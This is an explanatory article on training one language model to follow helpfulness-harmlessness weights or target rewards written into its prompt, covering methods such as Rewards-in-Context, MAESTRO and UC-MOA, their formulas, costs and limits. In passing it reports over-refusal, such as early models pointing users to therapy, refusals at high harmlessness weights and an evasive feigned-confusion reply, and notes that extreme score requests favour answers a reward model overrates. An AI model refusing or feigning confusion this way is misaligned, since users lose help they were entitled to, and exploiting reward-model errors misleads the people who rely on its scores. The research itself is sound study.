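# Writing preference scores into the prompt: how one language model is trained for many objectives, and why it may not follow the request

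## Why train one model for many trade-offs

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model to balance several qualities of its answers, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, where more of one often means less of another. Most developers set the balance once, during training, and every user gets the same one. Since about 2023, researchers have also built models that let the balance be set in the prompt. A user or an operator writes a few numbers, such as "helpfulness 0.8, harmlessness 0.2", and the same model should then answer with that trade-off.

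Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" three times, changing only the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list and added that the user should check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. A hunter would want one of the first two replies, but the operator of a children's homework site might well want the third.

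Researchers call each quality that they score an objective, and two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, have conflicted for as long as people have trained assistants on them. *Constitutional AI* (2022) points out that an assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" is harmless but useless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, at an early stage, many of the models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Changing the training data in this way shifts the balance for every user at once.

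### Scores and weights

To train for an objective, a developer needs a number. A reward model supplies it. This is usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives an answer a single score, and Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, describe the standard recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then minimises, over many such pairs,

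−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself.

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, or both. The models trained on both often did worse than the specialists trained on one. Of the test items that at least one specialist scored correctly, the mixed models got 57 per cent right on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on harmlessness tasks. This measure is a bit harsh, since it credits the specialists with every item that either of them got right, and larger models might blend the two objectives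 better. Still, the results are a reason to score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and combine the scores at the end with explicit weights.

A preference vector, written w, holds those weights as one non-negative number per objective. The numbers sum to 1, so users can read them as percentages (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*). The weighted reward of an answer is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its objective's weight. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "preference vector" to mean the difference between the parameters of two models trained on opposite preferences.

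Here is how that plays out for the hunting question, with invented scores. The pairs at the top give the weight on helpfulness first.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted reward at (0.8, 0.2) | Weighted reward at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Changing the weight on helpfulness can reverse the ranking even though the answers and their scores stay fixed. The list ranks higher than the refusal when that weight is above 3/7 (about 0.43), and lower when it is below.

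In the example, both scores run on the same scale. Suppose the harmlessness model used a scale ten times as wide, so that the list scored 3 and the refusal 9. At (0.8, 0.2) the list would then get 1.32 and the refusal 1.88, so a user who had put 80 per cent of the weight on helpfulness would get a refusal. Developers therefore tend to rescale the scores. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), for example, gives every objective a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Even then, the weights may not have the effect a user expects. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) observes that someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness may ask for (0.75, 0.25) and find that the model behaves differently from what they had in mind.

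The model could also give two other answers. A list with a reminder about licences scores 0.7 on both objectives, and a vague reply scores 0.5 on both. The list with the reminder is better than the vague reply under any weights because it scores higher on both objectives. The other three answers make up the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without loss on another. The list with the reminder has a weighted reward of 0.7 under every preference vector, which makes it the best choice for helpfulness weights between 0.25 and about 0.67. Researchers usually draw the front for averages over many prompts, with one point for each preference vector. If every weight is above zero, the answer with the highest weighted reward always lies on the front. If a weight is zero, it may not, because that objective could improve without changing the weighted reward.

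A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain in helpfulness offset any loss in harmlessness, which some developers don't want for safety. Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with a question about making a bomb, asked at 80 per cent harmlessness and 20 per cent helpfulness, and it's hard to see which users should get the 20 per cent helpfulness here. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within fixed safety limits. Such limits are constraints, and no fixed preference vector guarantees that a model will meet them. Adjustable weights are better suited to qualities such as humour or brevity, although helpfulness and harmlessness remain the standard test pair in the research.

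### From scores to a trained model

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model to give each next word of those answers a higher probability. The fine-tuned model often serves as the reference model in later training.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely, typically through an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and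 without the penalty the trained model could end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

This penalised problem has an exact solution. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same for the reference model, the best π is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

With several objectives, the weighted reward replaces r. If the reference model gives only the list or the refusal, with equal probability, and β is 0.2, then under the scores in the table the ideal model gives the list 93 per cent of the time for weights (0.8, 0.2) and 17 per cent for (0.2, 0.8). A larger β would move both figures closer to 50 per cent.

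Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the same formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one compares two answers. So the model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores in the reward-model loss:

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

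Training raises the probability of the preferred answer compared with the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the reference model's. The original DPO method needs pairs of answers with the better one labelled, but it doesn't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

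### Three ways to serve many preferences

All of this produces a model for one preference vector. The obvious way to serve more is to train and store a separate model for each. Each model is trained on a single set of preference weights, so it can't mistake one request for another, but the number of runs grows quickly. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 preference vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Gupta and colleagues call the approach infeasible in practice, since preferences vary between users and over time. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapted DPO to several objectives and cut the computation to about a third of what reinforcement learning needed, but each preference still required its own model.

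Kim and colleagues have a better way to limit the number of models. A model trained for one preference vector is often nearly optimal for similar vectors, so a provider can train a few well-chosen models and give each user the closest fit. Their algorithm trains a new model only when it cannot show that the existing ones already cover a given vector, and it removes redundant models afterwards. On a task with four objectives and a grid of 14,911 preference vectors, it trained 11 or 12 models and kept five. "Nearly optimal" refers to the weighted reward, and users can still choose only from the models the provider offers.

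The same work shows why evenly spaced weights make a poor menu. For the question "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", equal weights gave almost word for word the same answer as one of the two extremes, while weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave an answer unlike either.

A second strategy trains one expert model per objective, then combines the experts. Two objectives need two training runs, however many preferences there are. The best-known version, Rewarded Soups, averages the experts' parameters in the proportions of the preference vector. Nobody trains the averaged models directly, so their quality depends on how well averaging works. Gupta and colleagues point out that building a new mixture for every query also becomes computationally demanding as the number of objectives grows and users specify their preferences more finely.

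The third strategy trains one model that takes the preference vector as part of its input. During training, the developer varies the vector from prompt to prompt and rewards each answer according to the weights in that vector. After training, requesting a new trade-off takes only a few extra words in the prompt. However, the model has to learn to change its answer by the right amount in response to those words, which a model trained separately for each trade-off doesn't need to do.

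### What each strategy costs

Two comparisons measure training compute in GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Both used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and two objectives.

| Strategy | Lee and colleagues, 2026 | Yang and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One run per preference | 101.94 (eleven runs) | 1,477.1 (five runs) |
| One expert per objective, merged | 18.53 (two experts) | 622.7 (two experts) |
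| One model that reads the preference from its prompt | 8.95 | 153.2 |

In the 2026 column, the eleven separate runs took 101.94 hours and the two experts took 18.53, which is about 9.3 hours per run in both cases. The single model took 8.95 hours, about as long as one ordinary run, so it reduces the hours by a factor roughly equal to the number of runs it replaces. That factor is eleven against separate training and two against merged experts, and the factor against experts is presumably larger when there are more objectives. Lee and colleagues also found that their single model matched or exceeded the separately trained ones on the trade-offs it reached, as scored by the reward models.

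Training a single model doesn't always save time, however. In the same comparison, Rewards-in-Context, the method of Yang and colleagues, took 20.12 hours, and Panacea, which feeds the preference into the model's parameters, took 20.37. Both took longer than the two merged experts because they need extra training stages or extra passes over the data. Lee and colleagues, who made the comparison, also designed its fastest method.

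The 2024 figures are mainly of historical interest. Their tenfold saving comes partly from training one model for many preferences and partly from using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. One reinforcement-learning run in that comparison took about 300 hours, and Rewards-in-Context took half that. By 2026 the saving from supervised fine-tuning had reversed, and Rewards-in-Context needed about twice as much compute as one reinforcement-learning run in Lee and colleagues' set-up.

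Training costs also don't show whether the model follows the preference scores in its prompt. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, examined the method of Gupta and colleagues, which they considered the best prompt-conditioned method then available. They found that the scores of its answers varied substantially under the same preference vector. Scores under different vectors also overlapped so much that they were often a poor guide to which trade-off the user had requested.

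## How the preference is written into the prompt

A number in the prompt can be a weight, which sets how much an objective counts, or a target reward, which sets the score the answer should reach. For example, a user who writes "harmlessness 0.8" as a weight wants harmlessness to dominate the trade-off, while a user who writes it as a target reward wants an answer that the harmlessness reward model scores at 0.8. Xie and colleagues describe both as ways to use a language model's existing ability to follow instructions.

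The table shows what three methods add to a question when a user wants 80 per cent harmlessness and 20 per cent helpfulness.

| Method | Text added to the question | Position | Meaning of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-ODPO (Gupta and colleagues) | "Helpfulness: 0.2, Harmlessness: 0.8", between two lines that mark the start and end of a system instruction | Before the question | Weights, to one decimal place |
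| MAESTRO (Lee and colleagues) | "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful.", then a description of each objective | Before the question | Weights, as percentages |
| Rewards-in-Context (Yang and colleagues) | A marker for the harmlessness score followed by 4.0, and a marker for the helpfulness score followed by −0.8 | After the question | Target rewards, to one decimal place |

The numbers in the last row look different from the others because they are measured in standard deviations from the average answer in the training data. A target of −0.8 means an answer somewhat less helpful than average. The formula derived below computes these targets from the weights 0.8 and 0.2.

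Target rewards also allow many more requests than preference vectors do. With two objectives and steps of 0.1, there are only 11 preference vectors, but target rewards between −4 and 4 give 81 values per objective, or 6,561 pairs. Many of those pairs are useless, because no answer reaches them or because nobody would want an answer that scores badly on both objectives.

### What the numbers presuppose

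Any preference vector is a valid request, since some answer always has the highest weighted reward. But the weights mean little unless the scores have comparable scales, as the hunting example showed. Gupta and colleagues rescale every reward to roughly the range from 0 to 1 before they apply the weights. Lee and colleagues train on the raw scores, so they don't need to know the ranges, but the meaning of "20% helpful" then depends on the units the reward models use.

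Target rewards require more knowledge in advance, because the developer has to know the range of each reward and choose a combination that an answer can reach. To keep a few extreme answers from setting the range, Yang and colleagues draw 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and use the smallest and largest, generally around −4 and 4 on their normalised scale. If the rewards followed that distribution, only about one answer in 30,000 would score above 4.

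Reaching 4 on two conflicting objectives at once is even harder. Lee and colleagues scored answers from a model fine-tuned on the same dialogue data and found a rank correlation of −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness, so answers that scored high on one usually scored low on the other. A prompt that requests the maximum on both probably describes a kind of answer that was absent from the model's training data.

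Target rewards leave less room for interpretation than weights do. With the invented scores from the hunting example and a helpfulness weight of two thirds, the plain list and the list with a licence reminder both have a weighted reward of 0.7, although the first scores 0.3 on harmlessness and the second 0.7. A model could give either and satisfy the request perfectly, so a spread of scores under a fixed preference vector doesn't prove that the model has misread the weights. A target of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness would single out the plain list.

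In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) use each number in the preference vector, such as 0.8, as both a weight and a score to reach. They put the vector before the question, in markers like those of Rewards-in-Context, and train the model on two terms. The first raises the weighted reward, and the second penalizes the model when its average scores lie further than a set tolerance from the preference vector.

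They illustrate the reason with a toy game in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. Ordinary training on a weighted sum, run separately for nine weightings, gave agents that mostly did one or the other. The combined method gave results close to the requested proportions. The weighted-sum result is expected if the Pareto front is nearly a straight line, because the sum then peaks at one end of the line for almost every weighting.

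The combined method has two drawbacks. It needs rewards on a scale where a score of 0.8 is a sensible request, and it also penalizes results that are better than requested. For example, average scores of 0.9 and 0.3 exceed a request for (0.8, 0.2) on both objectives, but they are as far from it as 0.7 and 0.1.

### Turning weights into target rewards

Users of Rewards-in-Context still state weights, and a formula converts them into target rewards. In the simplest, linear version, a weight of 0.8 becomes a target 80 per cent of the way from the lowest reward to the highest.

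Yang and colleagues derive alternatives from an optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be the position of objective i's reward within its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. They assume that the reward an answer obtains rises with the reward the prompt requests, and in practice they treat the two as equal. The best targets are then those that maximise the weighted sum

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_N z_N

subject to a limit on how high all the rewards can be together:

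(z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + … + z_Nᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

The limit stands in for the Pareto front, and p, which must exceed 1, sets its shape. For two objectives, p = 2 makes the front a quarter circle. As p grows, the curve bulges outwards until, at p = ∞, it becomes a square and both objectives can reach their maximum together.

At the best point, raising any objective slightly must bring the same gain for each unit of the limit that it uses up. With u as the Lagrange multiplier (the price of the limit), this means

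wᵢ = u · p · zᵢ^(p−1)

so zᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^(1/(p−1)). Scaling the values so that they just meet the limit gives

zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / (Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p)

For p = 2, this means dividing each weight by the length of the preference vector. The length of (0.8, 0.2) is √0.68, or about 0.825, so the targets are 97% and 24% of the way up their ranges.

For p = ∞, the solution is zᵢ = 1 for every objective, whatever the weights, so the user's preference has no effect. Yang and colleagues fix this by setting the limit on each objective by hand to give the targets they want. With N objectives, an objective whose weight is at least 1/N gets its maximum as its target, and any other gets N·wᵢ. For two objectives, a weight of 0.2 gives a target of 0.4. This rule doesn't come from the derivation.

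| Mapping | Fractions of the range for (0.8, 0.2) | Targets in the prompt, if the range is −4 to 4 | Fractions of the range for (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 and 0.20 | 2.4 and −2.4 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| p = 2 | 0.97 and 0.24 | 3.8 and −2.1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| p = ∞, as repaired | 1.00 and 0.40 | 4.0 and −0.8 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

The last column shows that the linear mapping sets the requested scores too low for a user who cares equally about both objectives. It puts each score in the middle of its range, which is 0.0 after normalisation, the average for answers in the training data. The p = ∞ mapping sets the scores too high, at the maximum for both objectives.

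Yang and colleagues compared the three mappings on an assistant task and on summaries of Reddit posts. In their plots, p = 2 and p = ∞ gave very similar fronts, and both did better than the linear mapping. They adopted p = ∞ because it is simpler.

So higher targets bring higher rewards. But the comparison doesn't show which mapping gives users the trade-off they wanted, because two mappings can produce the same front while putting the point for a given pair of weights at different places on it. For weights of (0.8, 0.2), the two better mappings set targets for the less important objective that differ by about 1.3 standard deviations. Either that difference moved the points along the same front, or it had little effect on the model's output.

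### Replacing the numbers with symbols

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, object to putting numerical targets in the prompt at all. Citing earlier research on how language models understand numbers, they argue that models often misjudge small differences between numbers, so a model may not reliably work out which answers lie closer to a target. They don't measure how a Rewards-in-Context model's answers change when a target changes slightly, so this problem remains a plausible hypothesis about these prompts.

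Their alternative is to put a single letter in the prompt. The developer first trains a library of utility functions, usually ten. Each is a small neural network that turns an answer's scores into one number, which rises whenever any of the scores rises. The developer trains the functions to favour different combinations of scores.

Next, the developer labels each training answer with the letter of the function on which it ranks highest relative to other answers. In one example, an answer about merging onto a highway scored −0.85 for harmlessness and 0.63 for helpfulness. It ranked at the 68th percentile on the third function and no higher than the 57th on any other, so the developer labeled it c. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to write answers like those labeled c when the prompt contains a c.

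A user can still state weights. The system uses a linear mapping to turn them into target rewards, then picks the function that gives those targets the highest value. Alternatively, the user can rate a few sample answers, and the system picks the function that best reproduces the ratings. Both calculations happen outside the language model.

Letters also have the drawback of carrying no order. A model can learn that 3.9 is close to 4.0, but nothing about the letter c indicates that it is close to d. SteerLM, an earlier method, may have a related problem. It writes grades such as 0 to 10 into the prompt, and Yang and colleagues suspect that a short list of discrete values makes it harder for the model to extrapolate to rewards higher than those in its training data.

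Ten letters also limit the user to ten trade-offs, but this seems to matter little with two objectives. When Cheng and colleagues varied the size of the library, five functions gave a slightly worse front than ten, and fifteen gave no substantial improvement.

In the UC-MOA experiments, the method generally reached better trade-offs between objectives than Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups, with Pareto fronts that were further out. Training it on the assistant task took 11.3 GPU hours, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context and 69.5 for Rewarded Soups.

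It is less clear how much of this is due to the letters, because no experiment replaced numbers with letters and kept everything else the same. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the learned utility functions with simple weighted sums but kept letters in the prompts, the fronts got worse, so at least part of the advantage comes from the functions.

They also checked directly whether the model follows the letter, using harmlessness and humour as the objectives. When the prompt contained the letter for the ninth function, the answers had an average normalised value of 0.68 on that function and between 0.49 and 0.58 on the other nine. This is encouraging, but it covers only one letter, and the ninth function might score high whichever letter is in the prompt. Ruling that out would require the same measurement with the other letters.

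Two other scores are harder to use as evidence that a model follows the request. For each of 100 random constraints on the rewards, Cheng and colleagues took the setting most likely to satisfy it. The average probability of satisfying the constraint was 0.72 for UC-MOA, 0.67 for Rewarded Soups and 0.56 for Rewards-in-Context. This score measures whether a suitable setting exists, but a user might not know which one it is. UC-MOA also scored 0.52 on a "variance objective", against 0.16 and 0.07 for the other two methods. However, Cheng and colleagues describe this score in the main text as encouraging more variance, but define it in the appendix with a penalty on the standard deviation.

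### Describing the objectives

MAESTRO keeps the numbers and adds an explanation. A message after the percentages states that higher weights mean higher priority and describes each objective in a line. Harmlessness means "avoid harmful, unsafe, or unethical content", and humour means "keep it brief and casual", with quick clarifying questions or playful asides.

Lee and colleagues tested the prompt without this message, leaving only the percentages. The model then covered less of the front's extremes, where one objective has most of the weight. The loss was larger for humour and helpfulness than for harmlessness and helpfulness. They report the result only as plotted fronts, so the size of the loss is hard to state.

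They describe humour and helpfulness as the more conflicting pair, but they measured a stronger negative correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness. On the dataset they used for this test, the rank correlation between the two rewards was −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness and −0.43 for humour and helpfulness.

A more likely explanation is that "humour" is a poor name for what the humour reward model scores. By their account, it favours short, casual replies over long explanations. The description spells this out, while a model given only "80% humour" has to learn it during training. "Harmless" needs much less explanation. The test also removed the instruction to prefer the objective with the higher weight, so it can't show which part of the message mattered.

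Plain words also let a user name an objective the model hasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the prefix to name the other pair. The model's outputs traced most of a front. Given the same prompts, a model with only supervised fine-tuning covered a range a fifth to a quarter as large. UC-MOA's letters offer no comparable way to introduce a new objective.

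### Who supplies the vector

Most of these methods let the user choose the numbers, although an operator may want to restrict them, since Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores. Users may also not know which weights suit a question, so *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small adapter to predict them from the question. The adapter learns from answers that people preferred, whose reward scores a softmax function converts into positive weights that sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the hunting list's scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would give weights of about 0.65 and 0.35. The system writes the predicted weights into the prompt as text, as a default for when the user states none. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between updating the predictor and the language model, and adds the weight vector to the model's final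 hidden state instead of writing it as text. In both methods the softmax keeps only the differences between scores, so an answer scoring 0.9 on both objectives yields the same equal weights as one scoring 0.1 on both. Predictions learned from annotators' choices are a reasonable default, but the operator of a children's homework site would still need to set the weights by hand.

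## Supervised training on answers labelled with their rewards

A harmlessness marker followed by 4.0 has no special meaning to a model that has only been pretrained. Rewards-in-Context gives the number a meaning through supervised fine-tuning alone. It scores existing answers and writes each answer's scores into its prompt, as though a user had requested them.

### Labelling existing answers

Yang and colleagues began with HH-RLHF, a public dialogue dataset with about 160,000 prompts and their answers. Small reward models, one per objective, scored every answer. The researchers then added the normalised scores to each question in the format shown earlier. If a refusal scored 1.3 on harmlessness and −0.7 on helpfulness, the training example was the question, followed by the two markers with those scores and the refusal.

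They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 20,000 steps, with eight examples per step. The loss for each example is the usual one, with the scores r₁ to r_N added to the prompt x:

−Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, r₁, …, r_N, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token (a word or part of a word) of the answer.

Bad answers, such as rude or useless ones, stay in the training set. Their low scores are included in the prompt, so the model learns to write that way when the requested scores are low. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a developer would want to remove these answers because the model would learn to imitate them.

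### Adding better answers

Few answers in the dataset score well on both objectives, so the model writes new ones in a second, online stage. Yang and colleagues drew 20,000 prompts from the training set. For each prompt, they set the target score to the maximum for every objective except one, which got a random value. The targets might be 4.0 for harmlessness and 1.7 for helpfulness.

The reward models then scored the answers, and each answer went into the new training set labelled with the scores it actually got. Even an answer that missed its target was therefore labelled correctly. For example, an answer that scored 1.1 and 0.4 was labelled 1.1 and 0.4, whatever its target had been.

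Before training, the researchers set a threshold for each objective at the 0.7 quantile, the score that 70 per cent of answers don't exceed, and kept only the answers that beat at least one threshold. This filter is lenient, removing only about 42 per cent of answers if scores are roughly normal and have the correlation of −0.65 that Lee and colleagues measured between harmlessness and helpfulness.

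The filter also favours answers that score very well on one objective over answers that score fairly well on both. It keeps any answer in the top 30 per cent for helpfulness, however harmful. It removes an answer just below both thresholds, even though only about 2 per cent of answers would beat that answer on both objectives.

The final training set also included filtered answers from the original data, half as many as the new ones. Yang and colleagues trained on it for 4,000 steps and, for harmlessness and helpfulness, ran the whole cycle twice. When they removed parts of the method, the first stage alone gave a considerable front. Training on new answers brought most of the further improvement, the filter added a little, and the original answers made no significant difference.

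### What the model learns

The theory for this kind of training comes from research on agents that learn from recorded behaviour. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied agents that learn to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. To use such an agent, one requests a high total. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Bayes' rule gives the behaviour that the agent learns. For a language model with target rewards R, it becomes

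π(y | x, R) = P(y | x) · P(R | x, y) / P(R | x)

P(y | x) is how often y is the answer to prompt x in the training data, P(R | x, y) is the probability that this answer receives the scores R, and P(R | x) is the share of answers to x that receive R. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with R as a list of rewards, so the formula also covers the multi-objective case.

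A fixed reward model always gives the same answer the same scores, so P(R | x, y) is either 1 or 0. The ideal model therefore drops every answer whose scores differ from the target and keeps the others in their original proportions. The table applies this to the hunting question, with invented figures. Scores and targets list helpfulness first.

| Answer | Scores | Share in the data | Share at target (0.1, 0.9) | Share at target (0.5, 0.5) |
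|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of animals | (0.9, 0.3) | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Vague reply | (0.5, 0.5) | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusal | (0.1, 0.9) | 20% | 67% | 0% |
| "What do you mean?" | (0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 33% | 0% |
| List with a licence reminder | (0.7, 0.7) | 5% | 0% | 0% |

At (0.1, 0.9), the model gives a plain refusal two thirds of the time and pretends to be confused the rest of the time, because those are the proportions in the data. Something similar may explain an odd sample from Yang and colleagues. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model answered a user who asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity by replying "What do you mean? Can you explain more?" A clear refusal would have been more useful, but evasive replies may well be common among the dataset's harmless answers.

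When the target is (0.5, 0.5), the model gives the vague reply even though the list with a reminder is better on both objectives. It has learned to match the target, and a reward of 0.7 doesn't match a target of 0.5. Reinforcement learning on the weighted reward would make the list with a reminder more likely relative to the vague reply under every preference vector. With Rewards-in-Context, the quality of the answer depends on whether the formula that converts weights into target rewards produces a good target.

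No answer in the data meets a target of (0.9, 0.9), so the table has no column for it. For this target the formula divides zero by zero, and the model's output depends on how it generalises from other targets and prompts.

### Which guarantees carry over

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind gets close to the requested total under three conditions. The first is coverage: from every starting point, at least a share α of the recorded attempts must have reached that total. The second is near-determinism, which means that the same action in the same situation leads to the same result except with probability ε. The third is consistency, which means that the remaining request falls by the amount of reward already collected. The average shortfall is then at most

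ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where H is the number of steps.

An example shows why determinism matters. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise gives 0. If someone requests a total reward of exactly 1, the agent always chooses the second action, because only that action has ever given 1. Its average reward is 0.01.

Text generation with a reward model avoids this problem. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, and a finished answer always gets the same scores, so ε is zero. Consistency also holds, because the only reward comes at the end and the target in the prompt can stay the same until then. The bound is therefore zero, so the ideal model meets every target that has coverage.

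This guarantee applies only to the reward model's scores. Human ratings of the same answer vary, so training on them directly would bring back some of the randomness. A reward model also overrates some answers, and requests for extreme scores will tend to favour those answers. This may partly explain why Rewards-in-Context did badly when Lee and colleagues rescored its answers with reward models it hadn't trained on.

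Coverage is much harder to get. The theorem requires it for every prompt, but HH-RLHF has only one or two answers to each, so the model has to infer from other prompts what an answer scoring 4.0 would look like for this one. High scores are also rare across the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues found that most scores cluster in the middle, with few answers near the front. Under the same assumptions as before, roughly one answer in a thousand is more than one standard deviation above average on both objectives, compared with one in 40 if the two were independent.

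Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bounded the gap between the ideal agent and one trained on limited data. The bound is proportional to 1/α, so it is ten times larger for a target that is ten times rarer. It shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The bound describes the worst case, and a neural network may do better by learning from similar targets.

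The method had mixed results in their experiments. In one, a point moved around a plane and earned reward in a goal region, and the training data came from random walks. When a zone of negative reward surrounded the goal, few walks ended with a positive total reward, and the agents trained on requested totals never learned to get one. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the agents performed well, although the best competing method did better.

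### Targets that no answer can meet

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, object to this type of training mainly because a user can request a combination of scores that no answer can achieve. For example, a user might want a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. There may be no helpful summary that short, and they warn that the model's answer could then be uncontrolled. They argue this from the training objective and don't measure how often it happens.

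Yang and colleagues count on the model to extrapolate. When they tested one reward at a time, higher requested scores went with higher obtained scores, and they thought this trend could continue at larger values. Their results with two objectives also give some support for extrapolation, since the formula that can request the maximum on both gave a better front than the linear one. So an impossible target can push the answer in a useful direction, although the user can't use it to predict the scores.

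Extrapolation failed in another test, which used two pairs of rewards that tended to rise together. The correlations were 0.60 and 0.35, and the model did not produce a clear front for either pair. Yang and colleagues suspect that it learned the correlation and concentrated on one reward. Poor coverage in the training data could also explain the result. Many preference vectors translate into a high target for one objective and a low target for the other, and answers with such scores are common when objectives conflict but rare when they rise together. The failure probably matters little in practice, since users have less to trade off when objectives rise together.

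### Variants of the method

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came before Rewards-in-Context and has much the same structure. Dong, Wang and colleagues converted human ratings of seven attributes, including quality, toxicity and humour, to whole numbers from 0 to 9. They trained a language model to predict these labels, partly to smooth out disagreements between raters, and used it to label further datasets. They then fine-tuned a model on the labelled answers, had it write new answers, scored those and trained on them as well.

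For the new answers, SteerLM requests a quality of 9 and a combination of other attribute values that already appeared with a 9 in the data. These requests could therefore be met for at least some prompts. Rewards-in-Context instead requests the maximum on all objectives but one, whether or not any answer has achieved that combination.

When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 test questions, a SteerLM model with 43 billion parameters scored 4 per cent higher than ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers set quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0 for the whole test, so the result shows that the model wrote good answers by 2023 standards, but not whether other numbers would have changed them.

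Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out that the original SteerLM doesn't explicitly make answers follow the requested attributes. Their SteerLM 2.0 trains the model towards the Bayes formula directly. The model writes ten answers to each prompt, and each gets a weight of

P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / Q(y | x, a)

where a stands for the requested attributes and Q is the probability that the model which wrote the answer gave it. The weight is large when the formula makes an answer likely but the model rarely writes it. They also turn each predicted score into a spread of probabilities over neighbouring grades, so a near miss still counts for something.

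Two rounds of this raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-part instructions, from 8.17 to 8.28 out of 10. Both rounds again used one fixed set of attributes, so it is unclear how much better the model follows other requests.

Supervised training also lacks the penalty that keeps reinforcement learning close to the reference model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM moved far from the fine-tuned starting model and had very high perplexity, which means that a language model assigned its text low probability. DPO did not have this problem in the same comparison.

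Directional Preference Alignment, the method of Wang, Lin and colleagues, replaces target rewards with weights. The weights form a vector of length 1 and can be negative, so a prompt can ask for helpful, short answers with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity. For each prompt and each vector, the model writes several answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest weighted reward. The fine-tuned model then writes the next batch.

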